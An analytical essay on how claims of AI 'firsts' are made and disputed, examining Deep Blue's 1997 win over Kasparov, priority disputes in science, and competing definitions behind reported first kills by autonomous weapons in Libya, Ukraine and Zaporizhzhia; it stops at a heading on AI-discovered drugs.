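# How claims of a first AI milestone get made, disputed and used

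## What a claim of a first says and where it can be disputed

A claim of a first is a statement that a named system did a named thing, under stated conditions, before any other member of some class. Such claims are common in artificial intelligence (AI), where companies make them about their products, officials make them about weapons, and reporters put them in headlines. They cover acts such as winning a board game, discovering a drug, proving a famous conjecture and killing a soldier without human control. Historians date the field's progress by these events, and investors and legislators act on them. Many of the claims are disputed, often by people who agree on what physically happened but not on whether a word such as "autonomous", "discovered" or "general" describes it.

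Any claim of a first can be written in the form "system S did deed D, under conditions C, before anything else in reference class R, as evidence E shows". The reference class is the set of earlier events or systems the claimant compares S with. A qualifier is a word, such as "generative", "fully" or "end-to-end", that narrows the reference class. Headlines usually give only S and D, so the reader has to guess the rest.

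### Deep Blue through the five parts

Chess is about as simple a case as the field has, because its rules do not change, it has an official world champion, and anyone can replay the moves afterwards. In New York, from May 3 to May 11, 1997, the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a six-game match to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue by 3½ points to 2½. In the five-part form, Deep Blue (S) defeated the reigning world champion in a match (D), at standard tournament time controls (C), before any other computer (R), and the moves and the official result are the evidence (E). That claim has held up well, although in 1997 people disputed something in every part of it.

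It was not obvious what S was. The hardware was a 32-node IBM computer with 512 special chess chips, which examined roughly 200 million positions a second. Much human chess knowledge had also gone into it. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), an account by two computer scientists who followed the match in New York, reports that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin had worked on the program full-time since August 1996. Several other grandmasters tested it. Gerry Tesauro, whose own program played backgammon about as well as the best humans, helped to tune the evaluation function, which scores positions. The match rules also let the programmers change the program between games. In IBM's *Deep Blue*, the company's history of the machine, team member C. J. Tan sounds proud of this work: "we programmed it to play like a grandmaster". Every machine has builders, and their work before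 the game belongs to S much as a trainer's work belongs to a boxer, so it is a weak reason to say that a team of people beat Kasparov by means of a computer. Help during a game would be different, because S would then be a person with a computer.

After game 3, Kasparov suggested in public that people might be choosing Deep Blue's moves, which turned the dispute over the system into a dispute over evidence. In game 2, the program had passed over a queen move that would have won material and played a quiet bishop move to e4 instead. Kasparov held that only the top players in the world could have found the bishop move, yet at the end of the same game the program overlooked a draw that he considered easy. Schaeffer and Plaat explain both the bishop move and the missed draw by the depth of the program's search. Deep Blue spent about fifteen minutes on the bishop move instead of its usual three,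 because deeper search showed that the queen move gave Kasparov too much in return. The consequences of the bishop move were within the depth the program could search, while the draw was a few moves beyond it.

That account is convincing, but it came from outsiders who did not have the program's records. The moves could show that Kasparov lost but not who chose them, and the evidence on that point was in IBM's files. Kasparov asked for complete printouts of the machine's analysis, and he still did not have them when he wrote about the match in *Time* later that month. IBM denied the charge. Kasparov demanded a rematch, but IBM retired the machine, according to *Kasparov defeats chess playing computer*, a History.com article. The company later put the logs on the internet. Kasparov said in 2016 that his respect for the Deep Blue team had grown, though his opinion of the chess on both sides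 had fallen.

The dispute over D was about how much the match had shown. Deep Blue won, and much of the press took this to mean that a computer had overtaken the human mind; *Newsweek* had called the contest "The Brain's Last Stand". Schaeffer and Plaat congratulated the team warmly but did not accept that the machine was now the best chess player. In their view Kasparov had played the better chess and failed to convert his chances. In the last game he fell into a well-known opening blunder on his seventh move and resigned on the nineteenth. IBM had also paid for its match against the champion instead of qualifying through matches against other contenders, and nobody knew how Deep Blue would fare against a slow positional player such as Anatoly Karpov. They were right to be cautious, because six games against one man who was playing badly are weak evidence of how the machine would do against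 anyone else.

IBM was both Kasparov's opponent and the match sponsor, so it paid all the officials. Its team had prepared in secret, while Kasparov's games were public. He wanted a new match of ten games over twenty days, with an independent organiser and the logs of ten Deep Blue games in advance. Schaeffer and Plaat agreed that he had a point about the sponsor, but noted that the same arrangement had not bothered him in 1996, when he won. Kasparov also wrote that he had accepted the conditions. These conditions do not make the claim false, but "standard tournament controls" describes the clock and very little else about the event.

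IBM's history of Deep Blue gets the reference class wrong in one place. It opens by calling Deep Blue the first computer system to defeat a reigning champion "in a match under standard tournament controls". Further down, it repeats the claim without "in a match", which makes it false. Deep Blue had already beaten Kasparov in a single game at regular time controls in Philadelphia in February 1996, before losing that match 4–2. IBM reports the 1996 win on the same page, and the Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion* treats it as a milestone in its own right. Without the qualifier about time controls, the first would move back to 1994, when a program called Chess Genius knocked Kasparov out of a London tournament over two games at 25 minutes a side.

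### Why almost anything can be a first

IBM's short history lists at least five firsts in computer chess: the first complete program (1957), the first to play credibly (1962), the first to beat a grandmaster (Deep Thought, Deep Blue's forerunner, in the 1980s), and Deep Blue's game win in 1996 and match win in 1997. Such a list isn't dishonest, but it shows how easy it is to call something a first.

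Any event can be made a first by adding enough qualifiers. An event is first in a class if the class has no earlier member, and adding a qualifier that the event satisfies can remove other members but never add any. Each earlier event differs from it in some respect, and a qualifier based on that difference excludes the earlier event. An event with *n* predecessors therefore needs at most *n* qualifiers, and often fewer, since one qualifier can exclude several predecessors. Deep Blue's 1997 win over Kasparov needed two, to exclude his losses to computers in 1994 and 1996. The qualifiers don't have to be relevant to the achievement. Deep Blue was also very probably the first computer to beat a world chess champion above the thirtieth floor, because the match was played on the 35th floor of an office building.

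That claim is true but worthless, and it is hard to explain why without relying on taste. The most useful test is whether anyone used the category before the event. The claim fails because nobody had ever sorted chess matches by floor. Beating the reigning champion in a serious match passes easily, since it had been the main goal of computer-chess researchers for years, and a prize for the first program to defeat a reigning champion had been on offer since 1980. The distinction between slow and fast chess also passes, because players separated the two long before computers played well.

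When there are few records of earlier attempts, a reader can check whether the qualifier in a claim makes the task harder. "Standard time controls" made Deep Blue's task harder, because a long game gives a human time to find the flaw in a computer's plan, so a claimant who adds a qualifier like that is accepting a harder test. A qualifier that doesn't make the task harder deserves more suspicion. A reader can also ask whether the claimant would still think the category worth mentioning if a competitor had got there first.

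A claim of a first also implies that no earlier case meets the same description. This is easy to check for Deep Blue, because few computers ever played Kasparov at tournament speed and all of them did so in public. In warfare or drug development, the lack of an earlier report is weak evidence that there was no earlier case, because earlier cases may have been kept private.

### Why people fight over priority, and why there may be no answer

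A priority dispute is a quarrel over who did something first, or whose achievement it was. Scientists had such disputes long before computers. Newton fought Hooke over optics and gravitation, and Leibniz over the calculus. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton argued that vanity was a poor explanation for these disputes. Shy and modest people such as the chemist Henry Cavendish ended up in them too, and bystanders with nothing to gain often argued more heatedly than the people directly involved.

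Merton's own explanation is that science as an institution prizes originality. Scientists who publish a result give it away, since anybody may use it, and keep only the recognition of other scientists that they found it first. Anyone who takes priority from them therefore takes their whole reward. This explains the indignation of onlookers, who see someone breaking a rule of their community. It also explains the embarrassment of scientists such as Darwin, who wanted the credit but, under an equally strong norm of modesty, felt that they ought not to want it.

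The argument applies only partly to AI. Researchers in company laboratories still work partly for the recognition Merton described, but their employers keep some findings private and also use a first as advertising. IBM valued the free publicity from the 1997 match at $500 million, according to Schaeffer and Plaat, and its shares rose by more than $10. Such a claimant has two reasons, recognition and publicity, to want a precise, early date.

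Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, doubted that such dates always exist. His main example in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), is the discovery of oxygen, to which at least three men have a claim. The Swedish apothecary Carl Wilhelm Scheele was the first to prepare a fairly pure sample, but he published only after others had announced the gas. Joseph Priestley collected it in England in 1774 by heating red oxide of mercury, and took it for nitrous oxide. In 1775 he decided that it was ordinary air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, the substance that chemists of the time believed burning things gave off. Antoine Lavoisier repeated the work in Paris and in 1775 also identified the gas as air, only purer. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas, one of the two main constituents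 of the atmosphere, a conclusion Priestley never accepted.

A standard test helped hold both men back. To measure the "goodness" of a gas, chemists mixed two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide, shook the mixture over water and measured what remained. Common air and the new gas each left about one volume, so both men took the new gas for air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried other proportions and found that with four times as much nitric oxide almost nothing remained.

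Kuhn argues that the question of when oxygen was discovered has "no answer of the kind that is sought", because discovering a new sort of thing means recognising both that it exists and what it is, and different people can do these years apart. If having the gas in a bottle is enough, everyone who ever bottled air discovered oxygen. If the discoverer must also know what the gas is, even 1777 may be too early, because Lavoisier believed until his death that oxygen contained a "principle of acidity" and became a gas only by combining with caloric, the supposed matter of heat. Chemists kept the acid principle until after 1810 and caloric until the 1860s, by which time oxygen was a standard substance. One can say that oxygen was unknown before 1774 (leaving Scheele aside) and known by about 1777, but any date in between is arbitrary.

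"Discover" covers several deeds, and it is reasonably clear who did each: Scheele prepared the gas, Priestley published it, and Lavoisier recognised it as a separate substance. The puzzle seems to go away if the claimant specifies D. I think Kuhn could accept this with little damage to his argument. The quarrel was always over which of these deeds deserves the word, and more evidence about 1774 won't decide that, though better evidence can settle many other disputes about firsts.

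Kuhn also allowed for an easy case, in which the categories are ready beforehand, as with a new element that fills an empty place in the periodic table. People then see that something exists and what it is at the same time. The chess match was an easy case too. Everyone knew in advance what would count as beating the champion, so the event has a date, May 11, 1997. The claim that computers became better than people at chess is more like the discovery of oxygen. It was not yet established when Kasparov resigned the last game and is plainly true of today's programs, but no single day in between is the right date for it.

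This also limits the test of prior use. Nobody had a class ready for X-rays when Wilhelm Röntgen noticed a screen glowing that should have been dark. Kuhn says only that they emerged in Würzburg between November 8 and December 28, 1895. The lack of an existing class counts against a claimant in a contest or on a known problem, where people could easily have named the goal beforehand. It counts much less when the thing itself is new, and then we have to wait to see whether other people adopt the class and keep using it.

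### Assertions and declarations

The claims so far have all been assertions, which are true or false. Some sentences with the same grammar work differently. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin gave the example "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*", which doesn't describe anything. When the right person says it at the launch, the ship gets that name. If a passer-by grabs the bottle and shouts another name, the sentence has no effect, but it isn't exactly false. John Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) calls acts of this kind declarations. People who resign, dismiss an employee or declare war change the facts by saying so, and they normally need an institution to give them that power.

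Game 2 of the Deep Blue match shows the difference neatly. Kasparov thought he was lost and resigned. Within a day, analysts on the internet had found that he could have forced a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the other side cannot escape. The belief behind the resignation was false, and the resignation counted all the same. Had he held the draw, and had the other games gone as they did, the match would have ended 3–3 and there would have been no first to claim. (The other games might well have gone differently. Kasparov wrote that game 2 left a scar in his memory and spoiled his concentration.)

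Searle also described statements that are both assertions and declarations. An umpire who calls a player out is stating a fact about the play and can be wrong, but the call stands because someone has to end the argument. Prize juries, courts and regulators approving drugs work the same way. A company announcing a first usually has no such power. It is making an assertion, which outsiders may check. The same goes for an announcement that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks) has arrived, unless a contract gives someone's word on the matter legal force. People get confused when they treat an assertion as if it settled the question, or assume that finding an error in a valid declaration is enough to undo it.

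### The AI effect

A claim can survive all these disputes and still seem less important later. AI researchers have long complained that a task stops counting as intelligence once a machine can do it. The usual summary of this "AI effect" comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet." Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, called it an odd paradox in which other disciplines absorb each success and leave AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. Reading printed text and recognising speech are both examples.

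AI researchers questioned what Deep Blue's win over Kasparov showed about machine intelligence within the year. AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, held a workshop on the match in 1997, and the papers in its *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997) include "Deep Blue is Still an Infant" and "Chess Isn't Tough Enough". The Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* lists another, Richard Korf's "Does Deep Blue use AI?" Even Schaeffer and Plaat were ambivalent. They wrote that few people would have identified White as the computer in game 2, but they also compared the Deep Blue team to Houdini, and the victory to a sleight of hand that creates an illusion of intelligence.

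People can have good reason to revise their opinion of a task after a machine has done it. Critics call this moving the goalposts, perhaps from a wish to keep some special place for human beings, and sometimes they are surely right. But chess interested AI researchers largely as a stand-in for general intelligence, and many people supposed that a machine would need broad powers of thought to beat the champion. Deep Blue did it by searching an enormous number of positions, with an evaluation function that skilled people had tuned for chess. Its win showed that a narrow method is enough for chess, which is a good reason to value the win less as a sign of general intelligence, but doesn't make the claim of a first any less true.

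A reader can tell the two apart with a test much like the one for reference classes, by checking whether the critic said beforehand what would count. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had said what would count in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), where he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. After Deep Blue's single win in 1996, Hofstadter said that he used to think chess required thought and now saw that it did not.

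## The first kill by an autonomous weapon

There is no agreed definition of a weapon killing on its own, whereas everyone knew before the 1997 match what beating a world chess champion would mean. Journalists reported the first such killing in 2021, by a Turkish drone in Libya, and again in June 2026, in a Ukrainian test on the eastern front. A narrower claim followed in August 2026, about a Russian drone that had killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Under a broad definition, the first could date to 1943, when torpedoes began steering themselves towards submarines by sound, and under a still broader one, to the American Civil War. The facts are also harder to establish than in chess, because armies keep their records private and the weapon is usually destroyed in the attack.

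### Where the definitions put the line

The US Department of Defense has had an official definition of an autonomous weapon since 2012, in Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in January 2023. DefenseScoop (2023) quotes the current wording, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". ("Engage" here means attack.) The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference. A weapon counts as autonomous even if someone is watching it and can call it off.

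The directive's other category is the semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has already selected. It may do almost everything else by itself, including tracking the target, timing the shot and steering itself in. A heat-seeking missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft is semi-autonomous, although nobody guides it after launch. A missile whose seeker switches on only near the end of its flight also qualifies, as long as the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will find only the intended targets. News reports often ask instead whether a human was "in the loop" when the weapon struck, and many semi-autonomous weapons would fail that test.

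In August 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gave UN talks its own definition of autonomous weapons, which Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints. After someone activates them, these weapons "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". They strike when something in their surroundings matches a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target. The user does not choose the specific target, or the precise time and place of the attack.

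The UN talks have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, only a working description that their chair has revised several times. A late 2024 draft described it, roughly, as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify and/or select a target, and engage it, without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

All three definitions concern targeting without a person, but they differ on how much a person must have chosen beforehand. Under the US directive, a weapon does not count as autonomous if a person has chosen a "specific target group". That phrase clearly covers a column of tanks in a field, but it is much less clear whether it covers "whatever is at that petrol station", and the Zaporizhzhia case depends on this. The ICRC definition requires a more specific choice, since a user who knows only the type of target and the rough area has not chosen a specific target.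 The UN draft is the widest of the three because it uses "and/or". Read literally, it includes a weapon that merely identifies and attacks a target that a person has picked.

The ICRC and the US Department of Defense also treat mines differently. A mine explodes when something fits its trigger, which nearly matches the ICRC's description of an autonomous weapon, and the ICRC has called mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) does not apply to mines.

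The word "can" in the US definition also matters because it makes autonomy a property of the weapon, not of the attack. A drone with an automatic mode is an autonomous weapon even when someone flies it by hand, and anyone it kills then has been killed by an autonomous weapon, although no machine selected them. Headlines about a first kill nearly always refer to an attack in which the machine selected the target.

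### Weapons that came before the debate

The Mark 24, nicknamed Fido, was an American torpedo that aircraft dropped on submarines. Four underwater microphones around its body picked up the noise of a propeller, and the torpedo turned towards the louder side. Allied crews first used it in the Atlantic in May 1943 and sank several German submarines with it within weeks. The evidence comes from the crews' attack reports and German records of boats that did not return. Historians have since reassigned credit for individual sinkings, but the torpedo certainly killed men in these attacks.

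The crew also clearly chose the target. They saw a submarine, watched it dive and dropped the torpedo close to where it had gone under, usually with nothing else noisy nearby. Fido is therefore semi-autonomous under the US directive, and the ICRC's definition also excludes it. The UN draft might include it, because the torpedo found its target by sound and attacked without human intervention. Even then, the claim to be first would be doubtful, because German submarines had gone to sea with their own homing torpedo, the Falke, earlier that year.

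CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo", was a US Navy mine of the later Cold War that could stay anchored to the deep seabed for months. When its sensors picked up a sound that matched a hostile submarine, it released a homing torpedo. The people who laid it chose the area and the kind of sound, but not the particular submarine. Of the weapons discussed here, it best fits the ICRC's definition, but there is no public record of it killing anyone. The US directive would exclude it because it is a mine, although it has rather more autonomy than most mines because it launches a guided torpedo.

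The Patriot batteries used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq are a much stronger candidate, though an oddly neglected one. Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, and during the invasion its crews brought down two allied aircraft. On 23 March a battery destroyed a British Tornado, killing both men aboard, and on 2 April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The governments concerned acknowledged and investigated the losses, so the three deaths are beyond dispute.

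The two incidents differ in what the humans did. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry, Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile of the kind that homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired. The inquiry also describes the battery as operating autonomously, meaning out of contact with its headquarters, so searching old documents for the word can mislead. Paul Scharre, a military analyst, reconstructed the F/A-18 case in his 2018 book *Army of None*. Patriot had reported the aircraft as an incoming ballistic missile. The crew received an order to make their launchers ready and did so while the system was in its automatic firing mode, and it launched. On that account, nobody gave an order to fire.

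Nobody called this the first kill by an autonomous weapon at the time, and the directive came nine years later. Yet the directive classes a system of this sort as an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon. Under the directive, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Supervised weapons that defend a base against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they fire at "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, has annotated the new one. The exemption is reasonable because incoming missiles leave no time for deliberation. It is still uncomfortable that the clearest early deaths involved a category of weapon exempt from this review, and that both "materiel targets" had people inside.

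### Libya: a capability and a headline

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts published a long report on the Libyan civil war. One paragraph described an offensive that began in March 2020, in which forces allied to the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. It said that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" the troops and their supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. The panel added that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". About two months later the report made headlines, including "The Age of Autonomous Killer Robots May Already Be Here."

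The panel did not write that a drone acting alone had killed anyone. Its sentence about the pursuit uses "or", so ordinary remotely piloted drones could have made any given attack. Its sentence about programming concerns what the weapons could do. The next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", but these were among the Pantsir S-1 systems, vehicles that fire anti-aircraft missiles. Men may well have died in them, but the panel's report does not establish that. James Vincent wrote a careful article for The Verge in June 2021, reprinted by Rešlová, to cool the excitement, but even he took the casualties to be those of Haftar's forces in general.

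The experts Vincent interviewed disagreed about the rest. Zachary Kallenborn, one of the analysts who first drew public attention to the passage, thought it heavily implied that the drones had used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He also pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were firing in the same battle, so it would be hard to attribute a particular death to any one weapon. The manufacturer, STM, advertised that the drone could use machine learning to respond to targets such as a vehicle or a person. That June its chief executive told the newspaper Nikkei that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed the button. STM had a commercial interest in both statements, and neither is evidence about what Libyan or Turkish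 operators did.

Vincent also asked whether a kill in Libya would have been new. Israel's Harpy, a drone developed in the 1980s, can circle over an area for up to nine hours and dive onto any air-defence radar that switches on. Its maker calls it autonomous. Vincent remarked that a land mine qualifies if the definition is simply a machine that targets combatants without human oversight. Kallenborn answered that the Harpy reacts to radar signals, which children don't emit, whereas a drone that recognises people by camera can mistake a child for a soldier. It is therefore reasonable to add "with machine vision" to this claim of a first, because the qualifier marks a change in who is at risk. It also excludes most of the older weapons, and anyone making the claim should state it openly.

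### Ukraine: the maker's word

The Ukrainian claim is the most direct, and it rests on one man's account. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist that ten of his quadcopters had flown towards the Russian lines in 2024 in what he called "Terminator mode". According to his description in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, there was no video feed or other link to the drones, and "Everything it sees will be killed." He said his company had not repeated the trial. If his account is right, the drones were targeting soldiers, and the attack was autonomous under all three definitions because humans had chosen only a section of the front.

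It is less certain that the attack killed anyone than the accounts suggest. There is no video of it. Tom's Hardware reports that human-piloted drones inspected the area afterwards, and that the company concluded from this that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Two dead soldiers near the front line in 2024 could have been killed in other ways, such as by artillery or a piloted drone. Footage of the area from shortly before the test could have narrowed down the cause, but none has appeared publicly.

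Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) doubts that it will, because Ukraine's official position is that it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without a person. A government with that policy would stay silent about a real test, so its silence is weak evidence against Kokhanovskyy's claim. But he also has reasons to make the claim. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) notes that he wants Ukraine's rules on autonomy changed and is building a 64-drone autonomous interception battery. Still, he admitted to something his country's rules forbid, perhaps against his own interest, which makes outright invention a little less likely.

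Reports give the date as 2024, "around mid-2024" or "two years ago", and place the site near Bakhmut, Chasiv Yar or both. The two towns are close together, so the variation in place probably doesn't matter, but nobody has published the exact day or named the unit. Some reports also call the deaths confirmed, although the manufacturer can't independently confirm its own claim. Small Wars Journal wrote that the manufacturer "has confirmed" the deaths, then added "if true". The OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, calls it the first confirmed instance of AI systems causing human deaths in combat.

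### Zaporizhzhia: three deaths and a gas station

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded beside a building near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the fullest summary of it, lists why Ukrainian officials and drone specialists believe the drone had no pilot. The drone was one of about six, which had cameras but no antennas and were not transmitting radio signals. Investigators found that the drones contained a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. According to the officials, the computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted and contained images of the terrain for navigation and code listing the kinds of object the system had learned to recognise and attack.

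This is far better physical evidence than exists for Libya or for the Ukrainian test. Its main weakness is that nearly all of it comes through one side in the war. Reporters saw and photographed the wreckage of two such drones, but Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article. Nvidia confirmed from the reporters' photographs that the module was a Jetson Orin, but that does not show how the drone used it. Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident (Yildirim, 2026, *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*).

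In the investigators' reconstruction, an operator programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, and on the approach the drone chose its final target by itself, using what it had learned about propane tanks. It failed to fly around a building near the station and exploded.

The ICRC's definition covers this fairly easily, since the system had a target profile (propane tanks) and nobody had chosen a particular tank. The US definition is harder to apply because it depends on what the operator had selected. If the operator had selected the gas station, the drone chose only where on the station to strike and was semi-autonomous. If the operator had merely sent it to a place where tanks were likely, it was autonomous. One way to distinguish the two is to ask what the drone would have done if no tanks had been visible at the station but some had been in a yard next door. It was selecting its own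 targets if it would have attacked the yard, but not if it would have hit the station anyway or broken off the attack. The code on the module might contain the answer, but the published accounts don't give it.

The drone was aiming at propane tanks, so on any natural reading of "selected" it did not select the three people it killed. Similarly, a pilot who bombs a bridge and kills a man on the river bank did not pick that man as a target. The drone did not reach its target, and the immediate cause of the deaths seems to have been bad flying, which human pilots are also capable of. This could therefore be the first time an autonomous weapon killed civilians, but not the first time a machine picked out a person to kill. The Ukrainian test would be an example of the second, if it happened as described.

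The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the attack the first documented case of civilians dying in an attack by a Russian drone with an autonomous system. Her careful wording excludes the Ukrainian test and the deaths of soldiers, and "documented" allows for earlier cases that nobody has found. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) keeps only some of these limits, describing the deaths as the first inflicted by Russia without a human in the loop. That broader claim is hard to defend, because nobody is in contact with a ballistic missile during its descent either.

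### The same cases under different definitions

The table applies each definition to the attack itself, and not to what the weapon could have done in some other mode.

| Case | Was a death established? | What a person had chosen | US directive | ICRC | UN draft of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fido torpedo, 1943 | Yes | The submarine | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Autonomous, if identifying the target is enough |
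| CAPTOR mine | No known use in combat | A stretch of sea and a type of sound | Outside the directive, as a mine | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Patriot and the Tornado, March 2003 | Yes, two | To fire, on the computer's classification | A person approved the shot | Not autonomous | Not autonomous, as a person intervened |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, April 2003 | Yes, one | To ready the launchers, in automatic mode | Autonomous, with supervision | Autonomous | Autonomous |
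| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | No | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Ukrainian test, about 2024 | Only on the maker's word | An area of the front | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Yes, three | A gas station | Depends on whether the station was the target | Autonomous | Autonomous |

Among these cases, the first established death dates from 1943 under the UN draft and from April 2003 under the US directive. The ICRC's column also gives 2003, but only because the one mine in the table never killed anybody. If mines in general count, the date moves back to at least 1862, when buried shells left by Confederate troops at Yorktown, Virginia, killed Union soldiers. If the machine must have picked out human beings by sight, the date is 2024, but that rests on Kokhanovskyy's word, and without it no case has yet been publicly established. A reporter who calls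 any of the three recent incidents the "first" is choosing among these dates, usually without noticing.

The Patriot row is the most awkward for the newer claims. People seem to leave it out because Patriot is defensive, has a crew, and killed by accident. Those are real differences, but the usual definitions don't depend on whether a weapon is defensive or a killing is accidental. Zaporizhzhia was also an accident in the sense that matters here, because the drone hit a building it was meant to avoid.

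### Why autonomy leaves so little trace

Investigators can often work out a missile's type and the direction it came from by examining its fragments and crater. Who selected the target depends on the software and what an operator did beforehand, and the explosion leaves no evidence of that. Kallenborn told The Verge, "The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually." People on the ground see a quadcopter dive but cannot tell whether somebody several kilometres away is watching through its camera.

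Examining a drone's wreckage may not show whether it attacked autonomously. A drone with automatic and manual modes has the same parts in both, so the answer may depend on one setting, which was probably lost with the memory chip. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a 2021 commentary from the UN's disarmament research institute, adds that even an analysis of a weapon's internal components won't always reveal what it can do. It also warns against relying on documents, since contractors exaggerate the AI in their products and governments that use such weapons may deny using them.

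Missing antennas are better evidence, and they played a large part in the Zaporizhzhia findings. They rule out a pilot using radio, but a person could still steer the drone through a long optical fibre that unwinds behind it, as both armies do in this war, so an investigator has to check for a spool and a connector. Even a drone with no pilot may be flying to coordinates that a person typed in, like a cruise missile, in which case that person chose the target. To show that the machine selected the target, investigators need the program, and ideally a log of what the drone detected in its last seconds. In Zaporizhzhia they had the program because a module was unencrypted and several drones failed to explode. A more careful manufacturer would encrypt the module, which could keep investigators from reading the program.

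The side that fired holds the records that would settle most cases. But according to Small Wars Journal, weapons working with little or no data link may not leave even that side with operator logs or video, which makes unlawful attacks harder to prove and easier to deny. Kasparov could demand printouts from IBM, and the logs eventually appeared. No one is in a position to ask an army for its drones' settings, and an army that wants to keep a capability secret has good reason to let people believe that a human pulled the trigger. Kallenborn expected in 2021 that the first use of autonomous weapons would not be announced in a press release. The Ukrainian claim was made at a press event two years after the fact, which suggests that there may be other cases nobody has mentioned.

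### Whether the label matters

UNIDIR's commentary makes a good case that, with conflicting definitions and so little evidence, perhaps people should stop arguing about the label. The Kargu drones could probably pick out moving people and vehicles on video but could not set priorities or weigh legal principles. Their operators had also programmed them for the mission, which is a form of human control. They were "probably not quite killer robots, but also not quite dumb weapons". Many more weapons will fall into this grey zone, and any definition wide enough to cover them may be too vague to be useful. Meanwhile, a drone that searches for targets in a confusing place will constantly make mistakes, and these can kill people however experts classify the drone.

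The lawyer Hitoshi Nasu reached a similar view on different grounds in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021). Nasu considered the debate about whether the first death occurred in Libya misguided from a humanitarian point of view. The more important questions were whether the drones could tell fighters from civilians and spare the wounded and those surrendering, and whether commanders used them lawfully. The law already forbids weapons that cannot meet those standards. Nasu also denied that a human must make the judgment at the moment of attack. A commander can satisfy the law by sending such a drone only where there are no civilians, and an autonomous drone that hits only soldiers may be more humane than long-range artillery that kills everyone in the area.

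Nasu's argument works well for judging an attack after it has happened. The families in Zaporizhzhia need to know whether it was lawful to send an explosive drone to a gas station in a city, and the answer barely depends on whether a person or a program picked out the tanks. The argument is weaker for rules that apply before an attack, which need a clear line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A US official must know which kind a new drone is, because an autonomous one needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, and a semi-autonomous one doesn't. If finding the tanks at a chosen gas station counts as mere terminal guidance, a drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia would skip that review. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's definitions need an update, while there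 is still no agreement on what the term means. UNIDIR's commentary is inconsistent on this point, since its subtitle says the time to settle the definitions has come.

A ban could instead depend on features other than autonomy. The ICRC defines autonomous weapons broadly but would prohibit only those whose effects users cannot predict and those designed or used to apply force directly to people. It would allow the rest, with limits on the kind of target, the area and the length of time. Some of these limits would be easier to check than autonomy is. Investigators could look at the list of objects a captured drone was trained to attack and see whether it includes people, even if they couldn't tell from the wreck whether a person or the drone chose the target that day.

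## The first drug discovered by AI

Drug companies leave much better records than armies do. They patent their molecules, register their trials and publish many of the results, so outsiders can usually work out roughly what happened. Disputes over the first AI drug are mostly about what "discovered" means. US regulators approved an AI-discovered drug in 2022 if the word covers finding a new use for an old medicine. If AI must have designed the molecule, none had been approved by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a survey by a firm that sells AI services to drug companies.

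### From a target to an approved drug

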